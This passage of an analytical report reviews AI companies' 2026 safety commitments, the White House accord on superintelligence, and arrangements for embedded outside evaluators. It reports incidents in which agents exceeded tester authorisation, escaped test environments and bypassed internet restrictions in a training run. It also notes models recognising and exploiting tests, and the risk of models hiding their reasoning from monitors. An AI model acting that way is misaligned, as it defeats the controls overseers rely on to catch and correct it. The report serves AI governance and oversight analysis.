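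OpenAI's restricted release of Astra fits the promise better. The company limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI could have earned more by selling full access to everyone.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI reportedly shelved, is the clearest case of restraint. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that the model had not reliably kept to what testers had authorised it to do. If the report is accurate, a test result stopped a launch, which is the purpose of a safety framework. The decision also fits the expectation that leaders can keep a promise to hold back a model, because they can do so on their own. But the press account does not show that the framework required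 the decision. OpenAI may instead have concluded that customers would not want an agent that exceeded its instructions.

The new controls did not work everywhere. On 20 September, 33 days after OpenAI announced them, an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

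The September incident shows that the isolation was still incomplete, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's conduct was getting worse, because the company was now watching far more of its agents' activity. In July, an outside company detected the attack first. In September, OpenAI disclosed the breach itself within days and stopped much more of its work, although nobody had reported serious damage from that run.

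### How little outside checking there is

Nearly everything known about these promises comes from the companies that made them. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), found that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management efforts were still voluntary. Only a few jurisdictions had begun to make some of the practices legally required.

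Bengio and colleagues also warned that testing models before release had become less reliable. Models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. This particularly weakens conditional promises. If the test misses the ability, the condition appears unmet, and the company can sincerely report that it has complied.

An outside assessor could look for such mistakes, but even the frameworks that provide for one leave the company a good deal of control. Under version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. Its models did not meet that condition in February 2026, though it was already running trial reviews. Anthropic chose the reviewers itself until April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve them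 and to request further reviews. The annual third-party review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Anthropic said it was starting small because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice".

That lack of reviewers limits capacity, as the shortage of trained licensing officers did in Beijing, but companies with billions of dollars could have begun to fix it in 2023. Until September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders had no regular way to learn about a failed test environment unless the developer told them or the failure affected them, as it did Hugging Face. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures. Google DeepMind, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may have had controls that worked, failed to notice problems, or chosen not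 to disclose them.

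## The White House accord and outside evaluators, September to December 2026

In September 2026 AI companies made two sets of promises that would give outsiders a regular way to check their safety controls. On 12 September Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as an employee, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge for his company. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is broader and vaguer and includes an outside auditor as one of four layers of control. By early December the pledges to embed evaluators had led to several contracts, and the accord had a timetable.

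### What the six companies signed

According to Infosecurity Magazine, the signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The text fills about a page. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats
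2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Suppose an AI agent in a training run tries to get into a hospital's server. Monitoring software should raise an alarm. If it doesn't, the internal team should find the gap, perhaps by staging harmless break-ins and counting the alarms. The outside auditor should repeat that test rather than rely on the team's results. The auditor should then report the result directly to the board committee, even if the executive in charge of the training run would prefer otherwise.

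Banks and listed companies have long used layers like these. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord leaves out much of what supports them elsewhere. It has no penalties, no agency to supervise compliance and no certification process, and it does not specify what an auditor must test. When the companies signed it, it also had no dates. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that the government announced no means of enforcing it. Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for somebody to get into these models because they were so complex, although the third layer requires outsiders to do so.

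A company that ignores the accord could still get into legal trouble. Federal law bars companies from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced this law against firms that broke their privacy promises. But the FTC would struggle to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", since the accord does not define the word.

### Which layers already existed

All six companies had published a frontier safety framework by the end of 2025, so each had some version of the first layer in writing. But the controls had gaps in practice, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in 2026 in which models got out of their test environments. Infosecurity Magazine links the accord's wording on hacking to those disclosures.

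Fewer companies had documented the second layer. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 frameworks and scored seven at zero on internal audit. Only six of the 12 came from companies that did not sign the accord, so at least one of the seven belongs to a signatory. A team can also have little influence. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. This may be why the accord commits companies to have a team and to "empower" it.

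Anthropic and OpenAI had gone furthest on outside assessment. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published a review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. It found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI systems that speed up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR had also investigated the Hugging Face attack for OpenAI. Some of the other signatories had let outsiders test models before release, but those tests show what a model can do without showing whether the company's monitoring would catch it.

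OpenAI already had a board committee on safety and security, which became an independent oversight committee in 2024 with the power to delay a release. Anthropic has its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the trust is separate from the board. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so each must have an audit committee of independent directors. They could satisfy the fourth layer by adding a sentence to that committee's list of duties. The effect would depend on whether the directors understood AI well enough to question what they were told.

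### The dates set on 3 December

On 4 October Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the FTC's chairman, and two other officials. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported in mid-October that the task force had adopted its charter. The task force had 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, and it told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

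The task force met the signatories on 3 December and agreed dates with them. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, which it now owns. The table uses CNA's version of a Reuters report, which quotes the White House statement at some length.

| Due | Step | Reported wording | What meeting the date would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team | "agreed" | The company has appointed people |
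| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | The company has signed a contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models | "agreed" | The company has declared a control |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | "committed" | The company has written rules |
| 31 January 2027 | Board committee meets to review compliance | "will aim to" | The directors have met |

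The White House used its firmest verb for standards that the companies may be able to write themselves, and its weakest for the review by independent directors. The word "agreed" comes from Reuters, which used "will aim" only for the board committee. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) applied "will aim" to every step. If a company's committee first meets in February, the company will have missed an aim but arguably kept every commitment.

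None of the five dates is a deadline for having a working control. Faisal notes that there is no date for completing an audit. An auditor hired on 31 December will start a month before the standards are due, so at first there may be no standards to audit against. The directors could then meet to review compliance without an auditor's report, unless the auditor had started earlier.

The December statement also describes some duties differently from the accord. In September the companies promised to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The December version drops "hack" and changes "unintended" to "unexpected". After the summer of 2026, a company testing an agent's hacking skills might well expect it to try to escape, even though the company would not intend this. The accord has the auditor assess the company's controls, while the December statement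 refers to hiring one "to monitor model safety". An auditor who monitors the models could end up doing the company's own job, with nobody left to check whether it was done well. These differences may only reflect hurried drafting, but a company could rely on whichever wording is easier to satisfy.

The dates are still useful. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". On 1 January, a reporter can ask six companies who their auditors are. The companies' 2023 commitments to the White House set no date for such a question. If the task force's 120 days ran from 4 October, its report is due on 1 February, the day after the last deadline, so its leaders have reason to want something to put in it. Nuclear summits and the Paris AI summit put similar pressure on people with unfinished work.

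### Anthropic lets METR in

An embedded evaluator can see much more than an auditor who only receives documents. If a company's monitoring fails on weekends, an evaluator with access to the alert records can find the pattern, but an auditor who relies on the company's summary can find it only if the company noticed it and chose to report it.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, 33 days after the pledge. Reuters, carried by CNA, reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information, or the architecture of the models.

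Excluding customer data is easy to justify because it protects people who have no part in the arrangement. Excluding architecture could matter more. Developers often look for bad intentions by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. A new design that let the model do more of its reasoning in numbers nobody can read would weaken this check, and an evaluator who did not know about the design might not realise it. Architecture is also among the secrets a rival would most like to have. A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and AI companies told Reuters that disputes arise because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

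Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Another person said that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Under the terms announced the next day, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it conceals.

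This seems a reasonable compromise. If METR writes that Anthropic has removed a paragraph and that the report is misleading without it, readers will not know what the paragraph contained, but they will know to distrust the report. METR's review in May suggests it would be willing to say so.

METR is the only evaluator with this degree of access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier, and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
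- In the middle tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.
- The highest tier, METR's, adds access like an employee's.

Anthropic was also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to others, including Hugging Face. It said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the current review. Until then, Anthropic could block publication of an unfavourable review on the subject its strictest protections cover. It had allowed SecureBio to publish a pilot review of the previous report.

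Anthropic has largely kept its pledge, though with one evaluator and some exclusions. It still chooses its evaluator, and nothing announced so far would stop it from choosing a more lenient one later.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, collected the terms from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors.

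| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a broader study of monitoring awaiting agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
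| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

The work looks valuable. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The last claim matters because, if a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts could mean either that it behaved well or that nobody noticed. An AI company that only wanted to look responsible would probably have picked easier subjects.

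Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of what Altman promised. The engagements are short pilots. The assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He regards such checks as the main purpose of an embedded evaluator.

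Access to Slack matters because much of a company's decision-making happens there. Suppose monitoring software flags a training run, and three engineers argue on Slack for an hour before letting it continue. An assessor with only the monitoring records would see that there was an alarm and that the run did not stop. The assessor would need to read the conversation to learn whether the engineers had found a harmless explanation or were worried about missing a deadline.

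Apollo's publication terms are also tighter than METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. This protects OpenAI against gossip and mistakes, but it also means that an engineer's account of an unrecorded incident might reach the public only as a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement.

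OpenAI presents the agreements as the first phase. It says each assessor receives what its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data, intermediate versions of models, monitoring systems, and discussions with the people responsible. It developed the procedures with input from the assessors to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. It argues that the industry has not yet settled on norms for this kind of work. In a footnote, it acknowledges that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin of Encode called the METR project extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

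OpenAI also says the agreements carry out its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. A company can satisfy the accord by working with one outside evaluator who assesses whether its controls work. Transluce's study of the alignment tests covers part of this, as would METR's broader study of monitoring if METR and OpenAI agree on its scope. Altman had promised more than the accord requires, namely access like an employee's, so OpenAI could meet the accord without keeping his pledge. OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not the pledge, and Mowshowitz reads this as a retreat to the easier promise.

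Altman set no date, so OpenAI could still keep his promise in a later phase. But the company would find it hard to say it has been unable to, since Anthropic provided much fuller access a month earlier. OpenAI does have good reasons to start with one evaluator or one department. Few organisations can do this work, METR now has to staff projects at both companies, and every outsider with a login gives thieves another way in. However, these reasons do not explain why OpenAI kept all four evaluators off Slack.

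### The dismissed researchers

Before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to Mowshowitz, the ostensible reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified.

All three have criticised the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge, and say the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in his last week he had watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He said he had asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised access like an employee's, and that nobody had a good answer.

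Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. An AI company has to be able to discipline someone who shares secrets, even with a well-meaning evaluator. The three researchers have a grievance against their former employer, but they also know far more than most critics about how it treats evaluators. Balesni's account of the negotiations is at least consistent with the terms OpenAI later announced.

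Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking freely. An engineer deciding whether to mention a failed safeguard to someone from Apollo will probably remember that three colleagues lost their jobs over an outside collaboration. OpenAI could reduce this fear with little effort by publishing a list of what staff may tell an assessor and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it. Whistleblower laws offer limited help because they generally protect reports to authorities or managers, not to private evaluators.

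### The minimum conditions

Six days after the September pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The letter sets five conditions that can be compared with both companies' terms.

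| Condition | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI's first phase |
|---|---|---|
| Independence, with no other significant business between the two | A non-profit that Anthropic chose | Varies, and doubtful for Goodfire |
| Several organisations with different expertise | Three named, one with deep access | Four, each with its own subject |
| Open publication, with brief and limited redactions | No veto, and METR can challenge redactions | Redactions, and limits on using staff conversations |
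| Protection from retaliation | No public terms | No public terms |
| Access like that of senior risk staff | Close, but without model architecture | Selected materials and people |

Goodfire's position shows why the first condition is needed. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence. But Goodfire will use its platform to help OpenAI improve its training runs, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will be less free to embarrass OpenAI if it hopes to keep it as a customer. OpenAI would do better to call Goodfire a contractor and count only the other three as assessors.

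Anthropic meets more of the conditions than OpenAI, but not all of them. The letter allows exceptions to access only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Anthropic's exclusion of model architecture therefore exceeds what the letter allows, unless its own risk staff cannot see the architecture either. The fourth condition would protect evaluators from lawsuits and loss of funding, but not the employees who talk to them, which looks like an omission after the OpenAI dismissals.

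Some of the people who wrote or signed the letter work for organisations that could gain from it. Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, signed in a personal capacity, as did two of his colleagues, staff of METR and SecureBio, and a co-founder of a company that insures AI systems. Evaluators would have more work if every developer adopted the letter's conditions, but the conditions would also prevent them from taking some profitable work.

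Two months later, Transluce accepted terms under which it cannot publish its results on models used only inside OpenAI. The letter calls for findings to be published and allows only short, narrow redactions. Steinhardt may reasonably have thought that limited access was better than none. But if an organisation whose leaders signed the letter will work without its conditions, other AI companies have little reason to offer more.

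### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Much less is public about the other four signatories. The letter cites posts by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and by Musk as calls for embedding outside evaluators. It also cites Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, but nobody from Meta or Nvidia. By early December, none of these companies was publicly known to have an evaluator with access like METR's at Anthropic. All four signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and any may have already done so without announcing it.

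Meta has been required to work under a similar structure before. In 2019 the FTC concluded that the company, then called Facebook, had violated an earlier privacy order. The resulting settlement imposed a $5 billion penalty and required compliance officers, an independent assessor, and a privacy committee of independent directors. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the settlement prevented him from dismissing those directors on his own. In 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied, citing gaps that the assessor had found in its privacy programme. Meta disputed the allegation.

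If the FTC was right, an outside assessor can be useful even at a company that does not fully comply, because the assessor in that case found the gaps. But that assessor could report to a regulator, while an auditor under the accord reports to the company's directors, and it is not clear what happens if they do nothing. The accord also does not stop a dominant shareholder from replacing a committee that causes trouble. This matters at Meta, at Google's parent Alphabet, where the founders control most of the votes, and at SpaceX, which Musk controls.

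Nvidia and Meta face a more basic difficulty with the first layer. The companies promised to monitor their models "during training and deployment", but both have released models whose weights anyone can download. Once a customer runs such a model on its own computers, the developer cannot see what the model does or switch it off, and no internal team or auditor can change that. For open models, the companies can keep this part of the promise only before release, by testing more thoroughly or declining to publish the weights.

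### Who may audit, and by what standard

The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", which are different jobs. An auditor usually compares what a company does with a written standard, while an evaluator studies the model for dangerous behaviour that written standards may not cover. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly evaluators. An accounting firm would be better at checking whether someone acted on every alarm within 30 minutes, but it might not know what kind of attack should have set off an alarm.

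Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm reviews controls it helped design. Two companies could therefore claim to have kept the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the minimum qualifications and accreditation she proposes would favour firms like hers. Her criticism is still correct, and the National Law Review, which does not sell audits, says much the same.

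American accounting had this problem before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Enron's auditor earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. Congress responded with a law that set up a board to register and inspect auditors of listed companies, banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and made independent directors responsible for hiring them. The White House accord includes independent directors but not the other protections, and it does not specify who hires the auditor.

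Several groups are now trying to write a standard. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets terms for how evaluators and companies work together. Desai cites a joint offering from an accountants' association and the insurer AIUC, which combines an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to start their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They know the technology best, but they would be writing the rules for their own inspection. Signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

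State governments have begun to supply some of what the accord lacks. In the autumn of 2026, California adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors and a public registry of them. The registry can show that an auditor has passed a test of competence that the company did not set, but the accord does not require companies to choose auditors from it. Illinois will require large developers to undergo safety audits from 2028, at least a year after the companies' deadline for hiring an auditor. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act includes independent third-party evaluation. Unless it passes soon, each company can largely decide until the Illinois requirement begins what its auditor examines and how much the public learns.
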